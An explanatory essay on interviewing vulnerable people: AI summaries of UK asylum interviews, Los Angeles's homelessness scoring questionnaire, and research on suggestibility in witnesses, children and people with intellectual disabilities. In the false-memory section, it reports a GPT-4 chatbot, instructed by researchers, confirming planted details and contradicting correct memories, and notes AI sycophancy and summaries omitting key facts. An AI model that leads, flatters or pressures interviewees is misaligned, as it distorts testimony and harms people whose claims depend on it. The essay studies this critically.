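The Home Office's *Streamlined asylum processing* (2023), last updated in May 2024, is its guidance for staff on deciding claims without a full interview. John Tuckett, the current chief inspector, reports on 102 adult cases from January 2024 to June 2025 in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Officials had used a streamlined process in 11 of them, although the Home Office had told inspectors that it was using none. One office used it regularly and another never did. Many of the files contained no reasons for the decision.

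A generous process can also make mistakes in the applicant's favour. When the Home Office checked 47 grants of asylum in 2025, including some made after an interview, it concluded that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision.

People can still lose a claim without an interview or a refusal. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports 18,353 withdrawn claims in 2025. The Home Office, rather than the applicant, withdrew 12,843 of them. These figures cover the whole asylum system.

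Most applicants who receive a decision are interviewed first, but an interview can also miss important facts. Since 2023 officials have had about two hours per interview, and over 80% of those who answered a survey by Tuckett's inspectors thought this too short. The inspectors found cases in which the interviewer asked the applicant to keep answers short or did not properly explore important facts. The Home Office replied that it had allowed up to three hours since November 2024 and that the average interview took two hours and one minute.

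### An AI summary of the interview

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, officials deciding claims have been able to read an AI summary of it from a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the tool uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A second tool searches the Home Office's information about the countries people have fled.

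The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two offices. Officials who had AI interview summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. In a survey after the first phase, six of the 26 users who responded (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a sample it reviewed, and none of the 11 officials it interviewed thought that a summary had influenced them. But officials in this test never saw the summaries that specialists had removed. Officials also may not know when a summary leaves out a fact, so they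 are poorly placed to say whether the omission influenced them.

Suppose a woman from Eritrea writes on the form, with a friend's help, that soldiers arrested her in 2019, but says 2020 at her interview. When the interviewer asks about the difference, she explains that soldiers first came to her house in 2019 and arrested her the following year, and that her friend had treated the two events as one. The interviewer has asked a good question, and the transcript contains her answer.

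The AI then writes that she gave 2019 as the date of her arrest on the form and 2020 at interview. This is accurate but omits her explanation. An official who relies on the summary may refuse her claim because of the apparent contradiction. An official who also conducted the interview might remember what she said, but Neal found in 2023 that the Home Office was training some new staff only to interview and others only to decide claims.

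The summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References would help an official check a doubtful sentence. They would help the Eritrean woman less, because the sentence about her is correct and references don't show what the AI left out.

### Checks after the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first review. The specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the 203.

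Both figures are worse than the 9% in the pilot, but the tests may not have been equally strict. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Sam Illingworth, 2026) describes the current marking scheme, drawing on a published freedom of information response. A summary fails if it is of no use for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail a summary, so the Eritrean woman's summary could pass.

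Open Rights Group complains that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, estimated from the Home Office's overall caseload. The 203 summaries they checked would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points if they were chosen at random. The more serious problem is that almost all summaries now go to officials unchecked, whereas in the pilot a specialist checked every summary before an official used it.

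### Whether reading everything is a sufficient safeguard

Open Rights Group also commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, published in March 2026. The opinion is an argument by lawyers for a campaign group, not a court ruling. Its main objection is that the tools write new text rather than simply indexing the evidence, so they may "filter out" crucial facts that the law requires officials to consider. It also raises data protection law, because applicants who never see a summary cannot correct what it says about them. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the opinion's findings could help applicants challenge decisions in which officials used the tools.

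In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, answered in *Asylum* (2026) that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that the summary is only an aid. He added that regular quality checks cover whether officials have considered every document. A Home Office spokesperson made much the same argument in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

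An official who reads the whole transcript carefully will find the Eritrean woman's explanation, so the rule would work if everyone followed it. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reading transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes slightly too far, because people read a long document faster when they already know what it's about, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But some of the saving probably comes from skimming, and officials have strong reasons to skim. In the inspectors' survey, 84% of those deciding claims believed that senior managers put quantity before quality.

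A summary can also affect how an official reads the transcript. Someone who already believes the woman contradicted herself may see her explanation as an excuse.

The applicant is the person most likely to notice what the summary leaves out. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or specifically tell them that it has used AI. Showing them the summary would be an easy improvement, provided that somebody translated it. It should probably come with an open question, such as "What important facts are missing?" In the NORC experiment, people accepted nearly every category the AI proposed for their answers, including many that human coders thought wrong. An applicant who wants to please the Home Office would have even more reason to say the summary is fine.

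## The housing questionnaire for homeless people in Los Angeles

Homeless people in Los Angeles have had to answer questions about drugs, violence and illness without knowing which answers would help them, whereas asylum applicants at least know that an account of persecution helps their claim. For about a decade, the worst-sounding answers moved a person up the queue for a home, and interviewers were told not to volunteer how the scoring worked.

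The questionnaire was the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions released it in 2013, and that communities in at least 39 states were using it by 2015. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires local homelessness programmes to serve the people in greatest need first, but lets them choose how to measure need.

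There is far too little housing for the people who need it. Researchers from the University of Southern California, UCLA and elsewhere spent three years studying the form. According to their report, *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023), over 60% of the people assessed scored high enough for priority, but only about 12% got permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with services, within two years.

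### How the score worked

The Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *Survey Packet* (2018) contains the local version of the form. A person got one point for being 60 or older, one for sleeping outdoors or anywhere else outside the shelter system, and one for having been homeless for a full year or four times in three years. Four or more contacts in six months with emergency rooms, ambulances, hospitals, crisis services, police or jails added another point. Risk of harm, legal trouble and exploitation added one point each. Later questions covered health, drug use and daily life. The maximum score was 17, and Los Angeles gave priority to people who scored 8 or more.

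Suppose a 45-year-old woman has slept in her car for fourteen months. In the past six months she has been to an emergency room twice, and police have arrested her and kept her overnight, which counts as two more contacts. A stranger has beaten her up, and she has traded sex for money. If she says all this, she gets five points. If the remaining questions, including one about her drinking, add four more, her total is nine.

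She understands every question, but she has just met the interviewer, so she doesn't mention the arrest, the beating or the sex. Her score falls to six, or to five if she also denies ever losing an apartment because of her drinking. Her file then shows few problems, and someone else gets priority.

Her caution is reasonable, because in most other offices admitting to drug use or a crime can only hurt her. The Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System gave interviewers a script for telling her that the survey was not a housing application but might lead to better referrals. The script did not mention that answering "yes" about exploitation would raise her priority. Interviewers could explain a question, but their instructions called yes-or-no answers ideal and told them to avoid follow-up questions.

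One argument for keeping the scoring quiet is that if everyone knew what earned a point, some people would exaggerate, and those who didn't would fall behind. Officials could check a person's age later, but they would struggle to check whether somebody had forced her to do something. The packet gives a different reason, which is that people should not be referred to as numbers.

### What the scores predicted

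*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown et al., 2018) examined the records of 1,495 people who answered the form between 2014 and 2016. It tested the form's reliability and validity on smaller groups within that sample and found problems with both. The total score did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing a person had received did.

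Moses and Oliva point out that a 2018 study of the version for young people found that higher scores did predict a return to homelessness. The two studies tested different forms on different populations, so both could be right. Returning to services is also an imperfect test of a form used to decide who gets housed. If high scorers get the best housing and stay in it, the score will seem to predict nothing even though it identified the right people.

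CESTTRR tested the old form differently, by linking 71,747 Los Angeles assessments of 54,543 people to county records for the following two years. It looked for adverse events, which it defined as emergency or inpatient hospital care, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or death. When one person later had such an event and another did not, the form gave the first person the higher score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

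This measure counts only what county hospitals, jails and coroners recorded, so a seriously ill person who avoids doctors looks safe. Jail bookings also depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

The evidence on race is more consistent. *Invisible Intersectionality in Measuring Vulnerability Among Individuals Experiencing Homelessness* (Cronley, 2020) found that White women scored higher than Black women and than men of any race. Yet Black and White women were similarly likely to report that trauma or abuse had made them homeless. In Los Angeles, among people who later had an adverse event, the risk predicted from the old form averaged 46% for White people and about 40% for Black people.

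*Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026), which covers more areas than any of the other analyses, analysed 57,767 records from across Utah from 2014 to 2022. The records included the VI-SPDAT, a longer related assessment, and the versions of both designed for families. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans got lower scores than their counterparts, despite often facing higher risks. People of colour also had one of the highest rates of return to shelter when they got no housing. A low score could do someone serious harm. Across the whole sample, people without a housing voucher were back in a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 1,522 days for those in permanent supportive housing.

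This evidence doesn't show how much of the gap comes from people concealing things. A Black woman may score low because she doesn't trust the interviewer enough to tell the truth, or because the form counts hospital visits and she has stayed away from hospitals. Making disclosure easier would help only in the first case. Rehn found that repeat assessments agreed more when the same interviewer did them, which suggests the interviewer matters, though matching answers may still be wrong.

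Moses and Oliva defend using a standard form, though not this one. Without one, each caseworker had often decided, so a person's chance of a home depended on which caseworker they got. OrgCode began phasing out the VI-SPDAT in December 2020, complaining that some communities relied on the score alone and did not train their interviewers.

### What the people asking the questions thought

*Provider Perceptions of the CES Triage Tools* (Hill, Petering and colleagues, 2020) reports a summer 2020 survey of staff at homelessness organisations in Los Angeles. Over two-thirds said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious challenge. About half said the same of clients' trust in how the information would be used (52%) and clients' understanding of what the form was for (50%). Only 27% named the form's length.

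Almost none of the survey's respondents thought the form worked "very well" for any racial group. But only 45 of the 105 people invited replied, and 6% of those were Black. The survey also introduced these questions by saying that some people believed the forms were not working well for specific groups, which may have nudged respondents towards agreeing.

The following year, CESTTRR interviewed about 20 staff and 10 clients and learned that staff often used the form at the first meeting, when people were exhausted or in shock and had no reason to trust them. One client said, "I don't think I was aware that it was an assessment."

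### New wording and new meanings

The project recruited an advisory board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless themselves. Board members picked out questions that were confusing, intrusive or likely to frighten people, wrote alternatives, voted on them and tried them out in role play.

| Subject | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Any that "you don't take the way the doctor prescribed or where you sell" them | Any "that you choose to sell instead of taking", to support yourself |
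| Drink and drugs | Whether your use "led you to being kicked out" of a flat or programme | Whether drinking or drugs "may have created barriers" to housing |
| Jail | One or more nights "in a holding cell, jail or prison" | Whether police detained you "for more than 24 hours" |

The new questions about medicines and drugs come with a promise that a "yes" will not lead to punishment or other negative consequences. So does the one about whether anybody has forced or tricked the person into doing things. The promise directly addresses the fear of the woman in the car, but she still would not learn from it that a "yes" adds to her score.

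The kinder wording also changes which facts the questions cover. Someone who takes double the prescribed dose of painkillers should have answered "yes" to the old question but should answer "no" to the new one. The new drugs question does not specify whose drinking counts, so a woman who lost her flat because of her husband's drinking might reasonably answer "yes". Role play with board members who had helped write the questions was not a good way to find these mapping problems.

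The change to the jail question could matter most. A "yes" is now worth five points, and no other answer is worth more than three. A man held by police from ten in the evening until eight the next morning would have said "yes" before and should now say "no". But the five points come from a statistical analysis of answers to the old question, which was about nights in custody.

### From 35 questions to 19

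The researchers trained a statistical model on the old assessments to find which answers were associated with later adverse events, and how many points to give each. The model used only nine questions. The advisory board and local officials thought that this left out too much, so they restored some of the other questions, bringing the total to 19. This hardly changed the accuracy.

The best version of the new scoring reached 64% on the coin-toss measure. It still favoured White people, so the researchers adjusted it, which lowered the result to 60% but made the racial gaps much smaller. For Black people, the gap in predicted risk fell from 5.9 percentage points to 0.7. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, 57% later had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the old scoring.

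These gains are modest. CESTTRR also describes a model that used more information, about 100 facts including people's past contact with county health, benefits and justice agencies, and reached 83%. Part of that advantage is to be expected, since past hospital and jail records are good at predicting future ones. Still, asking people to remember a hospital stay adds little if the county already has a record of it. But the records don't include events that nobody reported, such as a beating.

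All the accuracy figures for the new form come from reweighting answers to the old questions, and nobody had yet answered the reworded ones. The researchers warn that if people answer more openly, scores could rise even when circumstances have not changed. If some groups open up more than others, the racial gaps could widen or narrow.

### New rules for the interview, and a pilot

The project also has rules for how staff conduct the interview. Staff should wait until they know the client, find somewhere private, and check that the client isn't hungry or exhausted. They should explain what the assessment is for and ask whether the client would prefer an interviewer of the same race, gender or sexual orientation. After the hardest questions, they should stop and ask whether the client is all right to go on. They should read the questions word for word at first, but may make small changes once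 they are used to the form.

Eighteen case managers from nine organisations tried this in 2022 and 2023, after two hours of training. Each began with two clients who had answered the old form within the past year. The researchers later added 13 clients to include more Black, older and transgender people, bringing the total to 49.

In a telephone survey afterwards, 98% of clients said they had been comfortable with the process, and just over half of the 30 who remembered the old form thought the new one was better. Interviews took about 20 minutes on average. One case manager learned new things about two clients despite having worked with them for over a year. Almost all the staff liked the built-in pauses. One explained that clients don't always feel comfortable asking for a break, even when staff have told them they can.

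Some of them found that the new questions needed less explaining, while others felt robotic reading the script aloud and wanted to use their own words. The question about HIV still caused trouble. It asks whether the person would be interested in housing for people with HIV or AIDS, and a "yes" earns two points. Someone without HIV who would take any home could honestly answer "yes". The board's suggested replacement opens with several sentences of reassurance, then asks twice whether the person is interested in such housing.

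The pilot could not show whether people told the truth more often, because the researchers did not keep the answers and so could not compare them with the same clients' answers on the old form or with any record. The clients also already knew their case managers, had no housing at stake and were paid $60 to take part. Because the wording, the rules and the relationship all differed from a typical first interview, nobody could tell which of them had put people at ease. The study supports the claim that the new interview is more pleasant, but only the impressions of staff suggest that it produces more accurate answers.

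### What Los Angeles has adopted

The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) found that the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) was still using the old form, which its spokesman called "long, cumbersome, and not trauma-informed". But the agency had made the score less important. People no longer needed one for temporary housing, and anyone with eight or more points could now get priority, depending on other factors such as whether they had the documents needed to move in.

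The new form became the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) describes a plan to train interviewers during 2025, let them start using the tool as they finished training, and then evaluate how people experienced the interview and whether the scores had become fairer. By April 2026, Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) told staff that the tool's 19 questions replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults.

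How much the score should count is still in dispute. One chapter of CESTTRR's report recommends priority for people who score 17 or more on the new scale, about 5% of those assessed, but the summary recommends no threshold. In December 2025, the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) asked whether recently lowering the required score had filled empty supportive housing faster. Funding may matter more than how the score is used. In June 2026, according to LAHSA, HUD announced that it would immediately suspend all funding to the agency.

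### Telling a computer instead

If some people keep quiet because they are embarrassed in front of an interviewer, they might disclose more to a computer. Charles Turner and colleagues tested this in a national survey of 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19, described in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (1998). They randomly assigned respondents to a paper questionnaire or to a computer that played the questions through headphones. Reports of sex with other males, of injecting drugs and of sex with someone who injected drugs were at least three times as common among those who used the computer.

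Respondents in both groups filled in their own answers, so having to speak to somebody does not explain the difference between the groups. Some may have worried that another person could easily read their completed paper form. The recorded questions also helped those who read poorly.

People's beliefs about the listener also matter. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who thought it was fully automatic reported less fear of disclosure than those who thought a person was controlling it, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. The system was much simpler than today's AI, but there is no obvious reason a more capable interviewer would remove this effect, provided people believe nobody else is listening.

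In a housing interview, somebody else knows who gave the answers. Warner and colleagues' *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (2011) shows how much that can matter. American soldiers returning from Iraq completed the army's routine health screening, which carried their names, and many then answered the same mental health questions anonymously. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. They would have had the same reason to hold back if the named screening had been on a computer.

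A housing office cannot ask anonymously, because it has to know whom to house. Under the consent form in the 2018 packet, the Greater Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System could share a person's name, social security number, medical history, drug use and experience of domestic violence with other organisations using its database. Consent lasted seven years, and withdrawing it did not erase everything. People could refuse and still receive services, but someone anxious for a home might be afraid to refuse. An AI interviewer that feeds the same database would spare the woman in the car an awkward conversation, but it would not give her any more control over who reads her answers.

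Collecting less information would probably help more. The old form gave an applicant one point for exploitation if somebody had forced her to do things or if she had traded sex, run drugs or shared a needle. She could instead read that list on a screen and answer "yes" once if any item was true, and the office could give her the point without recording which one.

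## Witnesses, children and people with intellectual disabilities

Some people give wrong answers in good faith because the questions have altered what they remember, unlike the woman sleeping in her car, who knew what had happened to her and chose what to say about it. Suggestibility is the tendency to mistake information in a question for one's own memory, and an interviewer can trigger it without meaning to.

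### False memories after talking to a chatbot

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed that the wording of a question can change what witnesses report. She later co-wrote *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested this on 200 adults. They watched two and a half minutes of silent security footage of an armed robbery at a shop.

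After participants played a short computer game, the researchers randomly split them into four groups of 50. Three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which were misleading. One group read the questions on an online form, and another got them from a chatbot that followed a script and didn't comment on the answers. The third talked to a generative chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that did comment on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to a police AI. The control group answered no questions at this stage.

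One misleading question was about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers had left their car, although the robbers had come on foot. After another game, everyone answered 25 questions about what they had seen, on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. The table gives the average share of those details that people accepted.

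| Questioning after the video | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 11% | 20% |
| Online form | 22% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 27% | 28% |
| Generative chatbot | 36% | 37% |

The 36% means that people who used the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 false details each. The paper sometimes wrongly describes it as the share of people the chatbot misled.

False memories became more common over the week in the control group and the form group, so the gap between the generative chatbot group and the control group shrank from 26 percentage points to 16. The researchers suggest that people had started to confuse the video with things they heard or imagined afterwards. The first memory test may have contributed, because everyone answered questions about the false details, including a robber's tattoo that did not exist.

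Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot's users were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. But the control group's average is lower than the lowest confidence score a false memory could get, so the average must include people who had no false memories. Part of the difference in confidence therefore reflects how many people in each group had a false memory.

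### Why the comments did so much harm

The generative chatbot planted significantly more false memories than either the form or the scripted chatbot, and it differed from the scripted one in its comments. Talking to a machine was probably not the main problem, since the scripted chatbot did not plant significantly more false memories than the form.

Someone focused on the camera when answering the question may not notice that it mentions the car. When one participant said yes, the chatbot confirmed the answer, mentioned the car again, said the camera had probably filmed it, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The participant had now read about the car several times, from a source that seemed to have the police evidence. The car would later seem familiar, and people often forget where a familiar detail came from.

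The chatbot also argued with people who remembered correctly. Another participant was not sure any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, that the tattoo was easy to miss, and that few people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing one.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the planted details as true and to tell people whether their answers fitted the evidence. The experiment therefore shows how much damage an AI interviewer can do, but not how often an ordinary one would do it.

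An honest system could still mislead someone if its file were wrong. Michigan's averaged wages could make a woman who started work in March look employed since January. Suppose an AI using those figures asks how many hours she worked at the bakery in January, and she says "about twenty", thinking of her usual week. If the AI replies that this matches its records, she may start to doubt her own dates, and the file will contain what looks like her confirmation.

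AI models also tend to agree with people without being told to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that when people asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Giving advice is different from interviewing, but an interviewer with the same habit would reinforce whatever answer came first. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. It is therefore safer for an interviewer to reply "thank you" than "that's right".

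### Later experiments

Largely the same team used a newer model, GPT-4o, in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). They gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read an AI summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot each came in an honest version and a version that mixed in false details. People who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) describes that effect as too small to rule out chance.

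People who used the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they recalled, whereas the chatbot in the 2024 experiment seemed to raise confidence. The study is not a close replication of that experiment, because each group had only 36 people and they were remembering an article they had just read.

In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second robbery video and wrote a witness statement with help from GPT. Some used the ordinary version, and others used one that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. Neither was designed to mislead them. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the robbery matched their actual recall more closely. With the ordinary version, people judged the intruder more harshly, and those who felt they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what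 GPT wrote. Some asked GPT what they might have missed, although it had not seen the video. The study is small and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether GPT made the statements worse.

A chatbot can also help preserve a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to a human interviewer, another third typed answers to ChatCharlie, a chatbot with questions based on police guidance, and the rest did neither. When a human interviewed everyone a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for the group with an early human interview and 38 for the group with no early interview. The early interviews also made accounts slightly more accurate overall. The paper's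 text and figures are inconsistent about whether early interviews reduced the number of invented details.

Recalling an event soon after it happens helps people remember it later. In the week a claimant applies, a benefits office could therefore ask her how her job ended, before anyone shows her the employer's version. Michigan's unemployment agency sometimes asked people about claims that were years old.

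### Measuring how easily a person gives way

The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published a standard test of suggestibility in 1984. The examiner reads the person a short story, has them recall it, and then asks 20 questions about it, 15 of which are misleading. The number of misleading questions the person goes along with is called "yield". Whatever the score, the examiner then firmly tells the person that they have made mistakes and asks all the questions again. The number of answers that change is called "shift".

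The two scores measure responses to different pressures. Someone may recognize a misleading question but back down when an official seems displeased. Chan's chatbot applied both pressures. It asked about a tattoo that did not exist, then told the person who doubted it that their answer did not match the records.

An interviewer who repeats a question can pressure people to change their answer, even without criticizing it, because they may assume it was wrong. This is a problem for a system meant to notice inconsistencies and ask about them. Explaining why it is asking would help, for example by saying that the form and the interview show different dates and that either could be right.

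### Questions that children cannot answer

Children often reply to questions that have no answer. In 1980 Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds whether milk was bigger than water and whether red was heavier than yellow. Nearly all the children replied, and some gave reasons.

Very young children tend to answer yes to yes-no questions, but this changes with age. In *Young children's response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions*, older preschoolers tended to say no when they could not understand a question. A two-year-old's "yes" and a five-year-old's firm "no" can therefore both be uninformative.

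When Amanda Waterman and colleagues later asked children yes-or-no questions about things the children could not know, many still said yes or no. The children were much more likely to admit they did not know if the question began with a word such as "what" or "who". Yet a 1994 review cited in the study of preschoolers found that 64% of the questions child protection workers asked were yes-or-no questions.

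### The NICHD protocol

The best-known attempt to change this is a structured interview named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* divides it into ten phases, and several come before any question about abuse.

The interviewer introduces herself and sets ground rules. The child should tell the truth, say so if he doesn't know or doesn't understand, and correct the interviewer's mistakes. She may have him practise saying "I don't know" by asking him the name of her dog, which he can't know. She then gets to know him a little and asks him to describe an ordinary event, such as a birthday party, from beginning to end. This shows him how much detail she wants and that he will do most of the talking.

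She waits until then to ask why he has come. She begins with open invitations and uses his own words to ask for more. She asks focused questions only after he has told all he can unprompted, and only about what is still missing. If he says yes to one of them, she goes back to an open prompt, such as "Tell me about that."

*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the types of question from most to least recommended. The same order could work in an interview about a lost job.

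| Type of question | To a child | To a benefits claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Tell me everything that happened. | Tell me how the job ended. |
| Cued invitation | You mentioned a game. Tell me more about it. | You mentioned night shifts. Tell me more about them. |
| Directive | Where were you? | When did you last work there? |
| Yes/no or either/or | Did he hit you? | Did you resign, or did they dismiss you? |
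| Suggestive | He hit you, didn't he? | You walked out, didn't you? |

*International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment* concludes that the NICHD protocol has the strongest research base of any protocol for interviewing children. According to research cited in *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback*, interviewers who use it ask more open questions, and more children disclose abuse. But more disclosures do not prove greater accuracy, because usually nobody can check what happened in a real investigation. Testing accuracy requires experiments with staged events.

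The original protocol worked best with children who were already willing to talk. In a revised version, the interviewer gets to know the child before explaining the ground rules and offers encouragement throughout. *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* cites several studies in which the revised version led to more disclosures than the original. The interviewer has to encourage the child to talk without praising any particular answer, which Chan's chatbot failed to do.

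### AI models as interviewers of children

Human interviewers struggle to follow the protocol, and their skills can fade quickly once they stop getting feedback. Early tests of computer interviewers had mixed results, although computers should do better because fatigue isn't a problem for them.

Sun and colleagues showed short videos to 78 children aged six to eight, then had either an untrained student or ChatGPT question each child. A researcher read ChatGPT's questions aloud. Both the students and ChatGPT had instructions to always try to use open questions, but 63% of ChatGPT's questions and 58% of the students' were closed. Only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions was fully open, such as "Tell me about his hat", although another 29% were directive.

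ChatGPT asked half as many questions as the students but got about as many different correct details per child. Open and directive questions drew more correct details than other questions, but also more wrong ones. With either sort of question, roughly one detail in ten was wrong.

Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, found that GPT-4 interviewed poorly even though it could write good questions. When asked to suggest the next question for 100 written excerpts, it gave open invitations 68% of the time, compared with 5% for people with a background in psychology. In a separate experiment, GPT-4 interviewed animated children on a screen, each with nine true details to reveal. It drew out an average of 1.6 details, compared with 5.4 for professionals who had practised with feedback.

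The animated children were reluctant to talk and changed the subject, and GPT-4 let them. When one child mentioned loving anime, the conversation moved on to penguins in a cartoon. When another said "I don't know", GPT-4 said that it was fine not to talk, and dropped the subject. This was kind and avoided leading the child, but the same approach would let an asylum seeker avoid talking about the assault on which her claim depends.

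*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) suggests dividing the work between AI and human interviewers. Children remembered an event more accurately after an AI had chosen the rapport-building questions at the start of the interview. But when the AI chose the questions about the event, it asked fewer open ones than trained humans did, and the children made more errors about central details. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from a crime research institute affiliated with the United Nations, treats this as a reason for AI to support trained interviewers rather than replace them. Sun's and Järvilehto's experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would probably follow the protocol more closely, but it is harder to guess whether they would cope better with a reluctant child.

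### Saying yes to opposite questions

A person can also say yes to a question without remembering anything, or even thinking about it. In 1981 Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad, and many said yes to both.

Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* summarises a 1995 review by Heal and Sigelman, who found that either/or questions reduced acquiescence. A question like "Are you usually happy or usually sad?" can't sensibly be answered with "yes". Some people chose whichever option came last, but showing a picture of each option reduced this and got more people to answer.

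Acquiescence may depend on the interview as much as on the person. The same review notes that it is stronger when a high-status interviewer questions someone of low status, which describes most interviews about benefits or asylum. *Questioning the answer* discusses work by Mark Rapley, who studied recorded conversations closely and argued that much apparent acquiescence came from how people asked the questions. Ramirez, in *Evaluating Acquiescence to Yes–No Questions in Fear Assessment*, found no significant difference in acquiescence between children with and without intellectual disabilities. If Rapley is right, designers might reduce acquiescence by changing the interview.

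Open questions are the least likely to lead someone, but they are also among the hardest for people with intellectual disabilities to answer. In interviews in institutions and in the community, this group gave appropriate answers most often to yes-or-no questions and picture choices, less often to either/or questions, and least often to open questions and spoken multiple choice.

Autistic children face a milder form of the same difficulty. *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* used the revised NICHD protocol to ask them about an event they had taken part in. They gave fewer correct details than other children in response to open questions, but what they did say was about as accurate. An official who mistook their short answers for evasion would be treating them unfairly.

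### Help that does not supply the answer

One way to help is to ask simpler questions. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reports that people with cognitive limitations have trouble with negative wording, abstract ideas, complicated rating scales, and questions about time or frequency. The more a question demands of them, the more likely they are to give a biased answer. "On how many days in the past two weeks did you do paid work?" would be a poor question for many of them. Going through a calendar with them one day at a time would probably work better.

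Pictures can also cause misunderstandings. In *Using Plain Language and Adding Communication Technology to an Existing Health-Related Questionnaire*, a woman called Ilene selected a photo of a man getting dressed, although she had no problem dressing. She explained that the man was standing, whereas she has to sit. She also selected the photo for using the toilet, because the man in it was not using support arms like hers. Without the interviewer's follow-up question, her file would have shown two difficulties she did not have.

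Visual aids also do not guarantee that someone can tell two questions apart. In *Supporting autistic adults with complex communication needs in making their voices heard*, people answered two questions about each of 25 areas of life: whether they were getting the right kind of help and whether they were happy with it. Five people gave the same answer to both questions every time. They may not have understood the difference, though someone who gets the right help might well be happy with it.

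No single format suits everyone. In *The comprehensibility and feasibility of the modified brief pain inventory*, younger children with cerebral palsy and those with cognitive impairments preferred picture symbols, while older children preferred paper. An 11-year-old boy who could not see the symbols just listened. An AI interviewer could offer speech, text and pictures and let people switch between them.

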